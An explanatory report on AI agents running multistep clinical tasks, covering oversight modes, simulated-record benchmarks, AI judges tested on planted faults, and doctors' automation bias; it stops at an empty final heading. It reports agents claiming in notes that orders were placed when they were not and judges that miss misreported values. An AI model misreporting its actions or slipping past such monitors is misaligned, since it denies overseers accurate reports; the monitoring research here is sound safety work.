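# AI agents that carry out multistep tasks with little human oversight in medicine and manufacturing

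## What an AI agent is, how it adapts and who checks it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through other programs. An agent might read a patient's record and draft an order in a hospital, or prepare the documents for a clinical trial at a drug company. An agentic workflow is a multistep task in which one or more agents decide at least some of the steps. How safely the workflow can run with few human checks depends a good deal on what can change in the software after testing and when a person reviews what it did.

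There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a simpler definition: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Each use of a tool, such as reading a record or placing an order, is a tool call. For clinical agents, Ardic (2026) treats planning, tool use and adjustment to intermediate results as core features, and memory as optional. He counts human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not a capability of the agent. This seems right, because a doctor's final sign-off may make a system safer but doesn't affect whether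 it is an agent.

An agent does not have to run on a language model. IMDA notes that older software agents ran on fixed rules or other kinds of neural network. Most of the recent excitement, though, is about agents that run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many products depend on, often products made by companies other than the model's developer.

### One potassium result, step by step

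Potassium helps keep the heart's rhythm steady, and a blood test that shows too little of it often leads to a replacement dose. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, a set of 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, turned this chore into an instruction: check the patient's most recent potassium and, if it is below the threshold, order a replacement. The dosing rule is 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts) by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L of shortfall, with 3.5 as the goal. With a threshold of 3.5 and a measured level K, that comes to

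dose = 10 × (3.5 − K) / 0.1 mEq,

so a patient at 3.1 gets 40 mEq.

In each round the agent may either finish or send one request to read from or write to the record. An attempt that runs past eight rounds counts as a failure. Here is how a run on the patient at 3.1 might go, with a chart check and a repeat test added because a careful clinician would want both.

The agent first reads the instruction, the current time and the hospital's codes for the drug and the test. It then plans to find the latest potassium value, look for reasons not to treat, order the dose and arrange a retest. Its first tool call returns a raw list of potassium results with times attached, and it has to pick the newest, which is the 3.1. Its next calls check the chart to see whether someone has already ordered potassium this morning and how well the kidneys are working, since they clear any excess.

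If a doctor ordered 20 mEq shortly after the blood sample, a further 40 mEq is no longer appropriate and the agent has to revise its plan. If the kidney results are poor, the agent should escalate, handing the case to a person instead of acting on it. Otherwise it writes the order for 40 mEq, checks that the record system accepted it, orders a repeat test for the next morning and stops with a short report. The agent chooses these steps based on what the record returns, rather than following a sequence that a programmer set out in advance.

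An agent can fail to revise its approach when it isn't working. *AgentEHR* (2026), a study of agents that work through health records, includes the log of an agent that searched for laboratory results by trying one code number after another with the same tool. Some numbers returned nothing and one returned a huge table of bicarbonate values, but the agent kept trying numbers from step 19 to step 28. The study also describes a cruder failure, in which an agent repeated an identical call for more than five turns in a row despite negative feedback. Such loops are obvious in a log, but a wrong value that the agent accepts early and then builds on is harder to spot, and errors of that kind can accumulate over a run.

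It is also hard to set when an agent should stop and ask for help, because it is dangerous if it never asks and useless if it always does. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent is somewhat sensitive to its own uncertainty, though Anthropic notes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

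Older kinds of software do much less with the same potassium reading of 3.1. A fixed script follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, such as alerting the nurse if potassium is under 3.5. A hospital could also let the script place the 40 mEq order itself, but it would then do so for every patient at 3.1, including the one whose doctor had just prescribed 20 mEq, unless a programmer had thought of that case. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) similarly describes rule-based systems as working within narrow domains and struggling as the data grow more varied.

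A risk score combines the 3.1 with, say, the patient's age and medicines in a single calculation and returns one number, perhaps an 8% chance of a dangerous heart rhythm within a day. The nurse or doctor still has to decide what to do about it.

A chatbot can explain what a value of 3.1 means and suggest a dose if someone types the value in. It has no information about the patient's kidneys unless the user provides it, and the user still has to place the order. In Jiang and colleagues' pneumonia example, a conventional model can recite the standard hospital treatment, whereas an agent could calculate the patient's risk scores, check allergies and earlier cultures, and queue the antibiotics for a physician to sign. Both may well use the same foundation model. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, explains that the foundation model supplies the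 language and reasoning, and the agentic system organises these into a workflow with tools, monitoring and revision.

A system that acts without a person is not necessarily an agent. Fan and colleagues mention an autonomous system that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care, but they distinguish it from agents because it has one predefined objective and one predefined path. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. For example, a script that orders potassium takes a consequential action with no autonomy, whereas an agent with permission only to read the chart can have plenty of autonomy even though it cannot order anything.

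### Four meanings of "adapts to new data"

People who say that an agent adapts to new data may mean any of four mechanisms, which have very different consequences for whoever tested the system.

The mildest form of adaptation is a change of plan within a run, as when the agent finds the existing 20 mEq order and drops its own. The software does not change, so the next patient gets the same system that the testers saw. However, testers cannot try every path, because the number of possible records is practically unlimited, so the agent can do something new even though its software is the same.

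*MedicalRSI* (2026) describes a medical agent that keeps memory between runs by writing and storing short notes, or "skills", for later use. One skill covers a variant of the potassium task: look for a value from the last 24 hours and, only if it is above 5.5, order an urgent electrocardiogram and a routine repeat test. According to the note, the model should choose the result with the latest observation time, wherever it appears in the list, and should not resend orders that the system has rejected. The model succeeded on seven of ten test tasks without the note and nine with it.

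Two extra successes are weak evidence of a general improvement, especially because the model wrote the note from attempts at the same tests, but they are decent evidence that a page of stored text can change what an agent does with a patient's record without any change to the underlying model. A bad note would persist just as a good one would. IMDA lists memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in an agent's memory, among the common security threats.

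Learning in the strict sense means changing a model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A static model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, while an adaptive model's keep changing as it takes in new data. Europe's draft rule on drug manufacturing legally distinguishes between the two. An adaptive model that had processed a year of potassium orders might dose differently in December than in January, with no note recording the change and no obvious date on which it happened. Dinc and Ardic object to this kind of unsupervised adaptation in clinics because it makes results harder to reproduce and complicates accountability. They would have the system log what it learns about its own performance and tie any update to a policy set in advance.

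In the remaining mechanism, a supplier replaces the foundation model, which requires no new data from the hospital. The company that sells the potassium agent may rent its model from another firm. When that firm releases a new version, the agent can start to plan, phrase its orders or escalate differently, even though its instructions and tools are the same. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, noted in November 2024 that products of this sort may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often", and that these models may not be medical devices themselves. The FDA may therefore be reviewing a product without reviewing the company that owns its most important part.

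So three of the four can change a system's behaviour after testing: stored memory, parameter updates in use and a new foundation model. A hospital can prevent each of these changes, at least for a while, by wiping or freezing the memory, insisting on a static model and holding the supplier to one version. The system's performance can still change for other reasons. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. One summary, HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), lists more ordinary factors that can affect performance, including the prompts, the sources from which the system retrieves information, and the interface. Another, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), covers retraining by the device's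 maker as well as updates by an outside model supplier.

A frozen system can also get worse when its surroundings change, for example when a laboratory changes its units or a ward starts to admit sicker patients. Drift is the general name for a change in performance over time, whether it comes from the data, the users or the underlying model. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, scored 49 studies of medical agents published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found no working means of detecting and correcting drift in about 98% of them.

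### Who checks, and when

There are three basic ways to keep a person involved. Under prior approval, someone must approve each consequential action before it takes effect, so the order for 40 mEq of potassium waits until a doctor signs it. Under live supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The order goes through, and a nurse at a screen has perhaps a few minutes to cancel it. Under later audit, people review all or a sample of the actions after they have taken effect. For example, a pharmacist might review fifty of last week's potassium orders.

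Real deployments mix these. IMDA describes a range in which a human approves every action, only significant steps, or only critical ones, up to an agent that needs no approval but may be audited afterwards. People also move along this range as they get used to a tool. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programmers, who can see their code break, but these data don't show whether a ward doctor with thirty patients would watch as closely.

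Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls from customers' own software. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are limited because Claude itself did the classifying, software engineering made up almost half the calls, and Anthropic could not see any review that took place later in a customer's own systems. The small overall share of irreversible calls is also a poor guide to any one product, since a prescribing agent might make several in an hour.

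Prior approval is probably the safest arrangement for a single order, but it works less well when a reviewer faces hundreds. IMDA warns that constant approval requests cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It advises organisations to keep each request short, state the risk plainly, and monitor how often and how quickly reviewers respond or override. Live supervision has a different weakness because an agent can finish an action before the person watching has understood it.

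For this reason IMDA prefers limits that work even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. A hospital could likewise set a maximum dose in the ordering system that the agent could not exceed, whatever its reasoning. The drug maker MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest get a light review, while the highest must wait for software that enforces company policy as they run.

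How closely an action should be checked depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that on the FDA's proposed scale, risk rises with the software's autonomy and the severity of the consequences. IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did a similar exercise for its own IT help desk, scoring every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, on its own, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

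An audit every two weeks works for passwords because a wrong reset can still be fixed two weeks later. In the potassium run, reading the chart changes nothing. The repeat test is minor, and a nurse can cancel it until someone takes the blood. But the dose cannot be undone once the patient swallows it. After that, it matters how soon someone would notice a mistake, and in this run the repeat test the next morning would reveal it. An agent that gave the right dose and forgot the retest would seem to have made a small error, but it would have removed the check on its larger ones. Factories have the same problem when a wrong setting shows up only in the test of the finished batch.

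Slow detection can also make clerical work riskier than tasks usually considered more dangerous. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a start-up founder said that software that wrote patient histories straight into the permanent record, with no human check, would at a large enough scale cause mistakes that severely affected lives. A wrong allergy in a chart, for example, causes no immediate visible harm, so it can go unnoticed. A professor of medicine in the same study thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient care, where the next visit allows a correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often final.

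### How far the word outruns the practice

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop medical AI, fit it into hospitals or use it as clinicians. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers found no shared meaning for "agentic". Developers talked about planning, memory and tools, while people closer to patients tended to mean automating a workflow with concrete steps. Some interviewees would not call most current products agentic because, in their view, each does one task. One professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" and said that whatever language models could not do in 2024 became the job of agents in 2025, and whatever agents could not do then became the job of "agentic systems" in 2026.

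The interviewees agreed much more about autonomy. Nearly all said that the systems in use needed continuing human oversight, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous". Agents were used for note-taking, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval. In clinical work, they helped prepare decisions that a person then made. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat some movement disorders, which cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect, which is a form of prior approval. The assistant is useful, but it falls short of the independent clinical reasoning that the researchers found described in vendors' marketing.

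The study concludes that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the system for diabetic eye disease was built to reach a diagnosis by itself, though by following fixed steps. The conclusion is more persuasive as a description of language-model agents in American hospitals in late 2025. It is also dated, because the interviews ended before Utah began its pilot of AI prescription renewals. The sample leaned towards academic centres and technical people, with few frontline clinicians, and the study relied on participants' reports rather than direct observation of their work.

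The research literature has a similar gap. Fan and colleagues found that most of the evidence on medical agents still comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. In the 49 earlier studies that Vatsal and colleagues scored, about 59% of the systems had no function for planning treatment or prescribing, and about 92% had no way to start work in response to an event, such as a new potassium result of 3.1.

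## Tests of clinical agents in simulated patient records

The potassium run took about half a dozen steps, but many clinical tasks take dozens. An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still fail often over a long task. Researchers mostly study this problem in simulated patient records, which are working copies of a hospital's record system where an agent can read charts and place orders without affecting anyone.

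### How errors add up

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent of each other and that nobody repairs them. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is then

pⁿ.

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If a check after every step catches 80% of errors and someone fixes whatever it catches, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 0.90. The formula shows how much small differences in the error rate matter over a long task, but it is less useful as a forecast because real agents violate all of its assumptions.

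Agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. If the record system rejects an order because a field is missing, the agent can fill in the field and try again. Mathematically, self-repair works like an outside check, except that it can also do damage. If an agent wrongly believes an order was lost and resends it, it orders the drug twice.

Many errors, such as looking up an irrelevant test, do no harm. If each step has a 1% chance of error and half of all errors are harmless, the chance of completing 50 steps without a harmful error is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.78, even with no checking. The formula also gives the same weight to a tenfold overdose and an untidy note.

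The most misleading assumption is probably that repeated attempts at a task are independent. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 100 long tasks. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of them on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded all three times on about 10% of tasks and at least once on about 85%, but the actual figures were 28% and 57%. So the agent does some tasks fairly reliably and repeatedly fails others.

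When errors are correlated, an agent completes more tasks consistently than the formula predicts, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Running the task again, or asking a similar model to review it, tends to reproduce the same mistake. A check that catches 80% of errors in general may catch very few of the kind a particular agent makes.

### From single orders to long consultations

Jiang and colleagues built MedAgentBench from the records of 100 Stanford patients, with invented names and shifted dates. They loaded 785,207 entries onto a server that uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a data-exchange standard that most commercial record systems support. The agent can use nine functions, such as searching laboratory results or creating a medication order. A grading program compares the agent's answers to questions with reference answers, and uses hand-written rules to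 check the requests the agent sends when placing orders.

The researchers never carried out the agent's orders, because they did not want to reset the server after every task and it takes about 90 seconds to start. Instead, the software sent the agent a message that each order had gone through. The test therefore measured whether an agent could write a correct order, but not what the order would have done to the record.

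In early 2025, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that required only information and 54% of those that required an action.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Cura 1T, a medical model from their own company, Actava AI, reached 94.0%. The company used benchmark scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, so its model's score is probably slightly inflated. The tasks have also been public since January 2025, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

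Scores under the same name are not always comparable. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of MedAgentBench with a better prompt, calculation tools and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure, while *GRASP* (2026) uses the same label for an extended set with multistep decisions and safety protocols.

Still, models have nearly solved the short tasks in the original benchmark. Ghafouri (2026) points out in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, so the 94% success rate does not show how often the models can prescribe correctly. Most of the potassium and magnesium tasks seem to involve patients who need no replacement, so the right action is to order nothing.

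PhysicianBench is a much harder successor. Its tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice, and they require an average of 27 tool calls. When an agent places an order, the simulated record changes, and a script checks the record for the correct order. Language models help to grade the agent's reasoning and notes. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 46.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%.

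These numbers are low partly because the scoring is strict. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and an agent that misses one fails the task. An agent that passed each checkpoint independently 89% of the time would pass about 46% of tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the two best models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion and more often left something out, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

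Across all 12 models, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning and 19% involved carrying out an action. When the two best models failed to carry out an action, they most often wrote the correct step in the note but never placed the order. A doctor who read only the note would think that the scan or prescription had been ordered.

More recent models have done somewhat better on a different set of long tasks. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) includes tasks such as correcting a faulty chest X-ray report against the patient's earlier images. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the benchmark's tasks. The mechanics of using tools no longer seem to be the main obstacle. In the simulated online consultations of *TeleMedBench* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon passed the tool-execution check 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 95.2% of the time.

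### Planted errors and AI judges

Reading the full log of every run takes too long, so developers increasingly use a second language model to judge from the log whether the agent acted correctly and safely. In November 2026, Ghafouri tested how well this works by planting known mistakes in otherwise correct logs.

The study used the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and 15 new ones in which patients did need potassium or magnesium. Two agents, built on the open-weight models gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Where suitable runs were lacking, as for nearly all the medication orders, Ghafouri wrote scripted ones. This gave 193 correct logs. The 416 faulty logs were copies of these with a single fault each. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as reordered fields.

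Six open-weight models served as judges: Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma tuned for medicine. The table gives the share of faults each method caught when the judges could see the whole log and had instructions to examine it step by step.

| Planted fault | Number | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker |
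|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Order placed or omitted against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 100% | 70% |
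| Order deleted, though usually still reported as done | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All faults | 416 | 84% | 87% | 91% | 71% |

The judges' accuracy depended far more on what they could see than on how Ghafouri instructed them. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty and were no more likely to flag runs with a planted fault. This is unsurprising for faults that leave the answer unchanged, since the judge then reads identical text. Adding the agent's tool calls reduced false alarms to around 40%. Adding the record system's replies reduced them to 7%, because the judges could then compare the agent's claims with the chart.

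Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve the judges' overall performance, and it made them worse at spotting misreported values. A fluent explanation may make a wrong number look right, though the study does not establish the cause.

Misreported values were consistently the hardest fault to detect. The average judge caught about half of them, and a majority vote caught only 35%, because the judges tended to miss the same cases. Ghafouri also read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine, the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

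The judges also differed in how readily they flagged runs as faulty. With the full log, gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of faults but flagged 14% of correct runs, while the smaller gpt-oss model caught 71% and flagged 1%. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge, including the general-purpose Gemma of the same size, caught all nine, so medical training does not guarantee a safer judge.

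The benchmark's own grader did well on most planted faults because it has the answer key, which a hospital would not have. But it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because it checks the answer and the order but not whether the agent consulted the chart first. Agents also make this mistake when no fault is planted. Of 587 ordinary runs that the grader accepted, the rule-based checker flagged nine in which the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked at the result that would justify that decision.

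The checker and a majority of the judges together caught 97% of the planted faults without the answer key. This result is encouraging because fixed rules and language models seem to miss different faults. The figure would probably be lower in practice because Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, and each log contained only one fault. Ghafouri also chose the correct logs because they passed the checker, so the study cannot measure how often the checker would flag correct work.

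False alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of runs did. At the 1% rate, a pharmacist would see three false warnings for every true one, and experiments on human reviewers suggest that people might eventually stop reading the warnings.

The average detection rate of 84% is close to the 80% in the earlier arithmetic, but the rate for misreported values is only 49%. If a judge with these detection rates checked every step of a 50-step task, and the agent still made errors in 1% of steps, all of them misreported values, the chance of a clean run would be about 0.77 instead of 0.90.

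### When the tools fail

Most of these tests use a record system that works perfectly, but hospital software does not. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the MedAgentBench tasks so that orders take effect, and adds six kinds of tool fault. The server might reject a search term that used to work, fail briefly, or time out in the middle of an order without confirming whether it went through. It might also return an out-of-date result, another patient's data, or a preliminary result that conflicts with the final one.

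The researchers tested eight small open-weight models, one of them in two settings. When a fault was present, each model failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the tasks it could complete when the tools worked.

If an agent orders 40 mEq of potassium and the request times out, it receives the same error message whether or not the order is in the record. Ordinary software often responds by trying again. With one Qwen model, automatic retries produced a duplicate in 51 of the 60 cases where the original order had gone through, compared with five without them. For the patient with a potassium level of 3.1, a duplicate would mean 80 mEq on order.

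The researchers' remedy, MedGuard, is software that sits between the agent and the record. It checks for equivalent orders before the agent places a new one and again after a timeout. If exactly one new order has appeared, it counts the job as done. If none has, it resends the order once. With MedGuard, none of the models created a duplicate in these cases, and the Qwen model's success rate on faulty tools rose from 44.8% to 88.6%, about the same as when the tools worked.

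Giving the agent written recovery instructions was much less effective than using MedGuard. GPT-OSS-20B's success rate was 70.0% with no help, 69.4% with a checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. This fits IMDA's preference for limits built into the software.

However, the guard made only some agents safer. Zhan and colleagues also counted runs that left the record in a state the task forbade, for example with an unnecessary order or an order for the wrong patient. Among 202 faulty runs that required an action, the guard cut the number of such runs from 67 to 5 for Gemma but increased it from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi.

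In a further test with Qwen3.5, the guard eliminated all 12 unsafe outcomes, but completed tasks fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. The guard had replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent apparently could no longer correct its requests. Unsafe outcomes may have fallen partly because the agent placed fewer orders.

The guard's logic also depends on an up-to-date record that no one else is changing. When new orders appeared after a short delay, all four models in that test failed all 60 cases. When a second user was writing to the same chart, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only half of the cases. Both situations seem likely in a busy hospital. The study did not estimate how often real tools fail, and it left out the leading commercial models, which may recover better.

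### Right answers and missing evidence

An agent can also have working tools and reach the correct answer but still do the job badly. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about real, de-identified hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible answers were yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%.

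Clinicians had also listed shortcuts that an agent must not take, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when correct answers that used a forbidden shortcut were not counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%, although its raw accuracy was close to that of the leading models.

The more serious finding for unattended use is that the systems gave a definite yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the record could not settle the question. The opposite mistake, declining to answer when the record was clear, occurred in 7.3% to 16.5% of cases. All 16 systems leaned towards answering too readily. A hospital that relies on its agent to escalate difficult cases would therefore miss many of them.

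One case involved a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had taken a sample of the fluid, so it was impossible to confirm or rule out an infection. Thirteen of the 16 systems answered anyway, with stated confidence from 78% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one to flag the missing work-up, and it still answered "no". The three systems that correctly chose "not enough data" had documented none of the checks that would justify that answer.

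Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on each of 148 cases. The systems gave the same wrong answer all three times on 13.5% to 20.9% of the cases, so asking again would not have helped much. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from its lowest level to its highest increased its score only from 71.6% to 72.3%.

The answer key for this test is imperfect. Three AI models voted on the correct answers, and one of them, GPT-5.5, also ranked first on the test. Clinicians agreed with the vote in 64 of the 70 sampled cases that had a majority answer, but they worked from evidence the models had gathered. When two clinicians reviewed the same cases, they agreed 80% of the time. Some apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements, though this is unlikely to explain why every system was too ready to answer.

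### What a simulated record leaves out

The patient in a simulated record does not respond to treatment. An order for 40 mEq of potassium may appear in the list of orders, but it has no effect on the next morning's blood test, so nobody learns whether the dose worked or whether the retest would have exposed a mistake. Researchers can only estimate harm. Ghafouri used rules to assign it, without review by clinicians, and Zhan and colleagues say that the frequency of unsafe states in their study is not a rate of injury.

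The tests also leave out hospital staff. A nurse might question an odd dose, which would make the agent's errors less dangerous than the tests imply, but a tired doctor might approve fifty orders without reading them. In *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that even a simulation with interruptions and handovers cannot measure patient safety, workload or time saved, and that researchers should state whether each result concerns a model, an agent or a simulated workflow. The paper proposes a method and reports no results, but its rule for describing results would prevent many exaggerated claims based on benchmark scores.

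Small tests can miss rare errors. An agent that makes a potentially fatal error once in 10,000 orders would have about a 97% chance of completing a 300-order test without making one. In a hospital where it placed 1,000 orders a day, it would make one about every ten days. Planting faults partly solves this, because researchers can study a tenfold overdose without waiting for one to happen, but it works only for errors that somebody has thought of.

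## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's errors

Prior approval, live supervision and later audit all depend on a person noticing when the agent is wrong. Simulated records cannot test this because they contain no staff. Researchers have mostly studied it by giving doctors written cases and advice from a language model, then observing how they respond when the advice is bad. These experiments most resemble prior approval, since the doctor sees the advice before anything happens to a patient.

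### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

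The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with errors planted for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. Doctors got half marks on this measure for a reasonable alternative, according to the trial's registration on MedPath.

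These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the main score covers all six cases and the whole loss came from the three with errors, the gap on those three was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial was small, took place in one country and used written cases. More importantly, it had no group working without AI. A doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone could still score lower than a doctor who had been given the right answer, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group missed rather than harm from bad advice. The trial does show that even with training and free choice, doctors' results still depended on the quality of the advice.

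Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with design limitations, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right about the size of the effects, though studies have fairly consistently found harm.

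In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers recorded each physician's answers before and after they saw CORA's, so they could see who abandoned a correct answer.

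Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When a doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors did so in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

It was reasonable for the doctors to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a cue that is usually informative can be very persuasive when it is misleading. The comparison rests on only 48 decisions, however, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder.

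Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The comparison did not test whether they would notice a mistake.

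### A thousand actions and one reviewer

Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, that 2% of them are wrong, and that a person reviews every action and catches 60% of the errors. Then

errors = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20,

caught = 20 × 0.60 = 12,

missed = 20 − 12 = 8.

Reviewing 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours and cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.8%. If the reviewer approves each action before it is carried out, 12 of the 20 errors are stopped before they do any harm. If the reviewer audits the actions afterward, all 20 errors have already taken effect, and the reviewer can repair only those that are reversible.

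The 60% is an assumption, though it is close to the 64.6% in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, where the doctors had already worked out the right answer. If all 20 errors came with convincing citations and the reviewer did as badly as those doctors, the reviewer would catch about 7. If none of the errors came with a convincing citation, the reviewer would catch about 18.

A hospital can't judge its reviewers well by how often they agree with the agent. If the reviewer in the example raises no false alarms, she approves 98.8% of the actions. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. The doctors' agreement rates in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals are ambiguous for the same reason. A hospital could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors, as Ghafouri did to test AI judges.

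### Why reviewers miss errors

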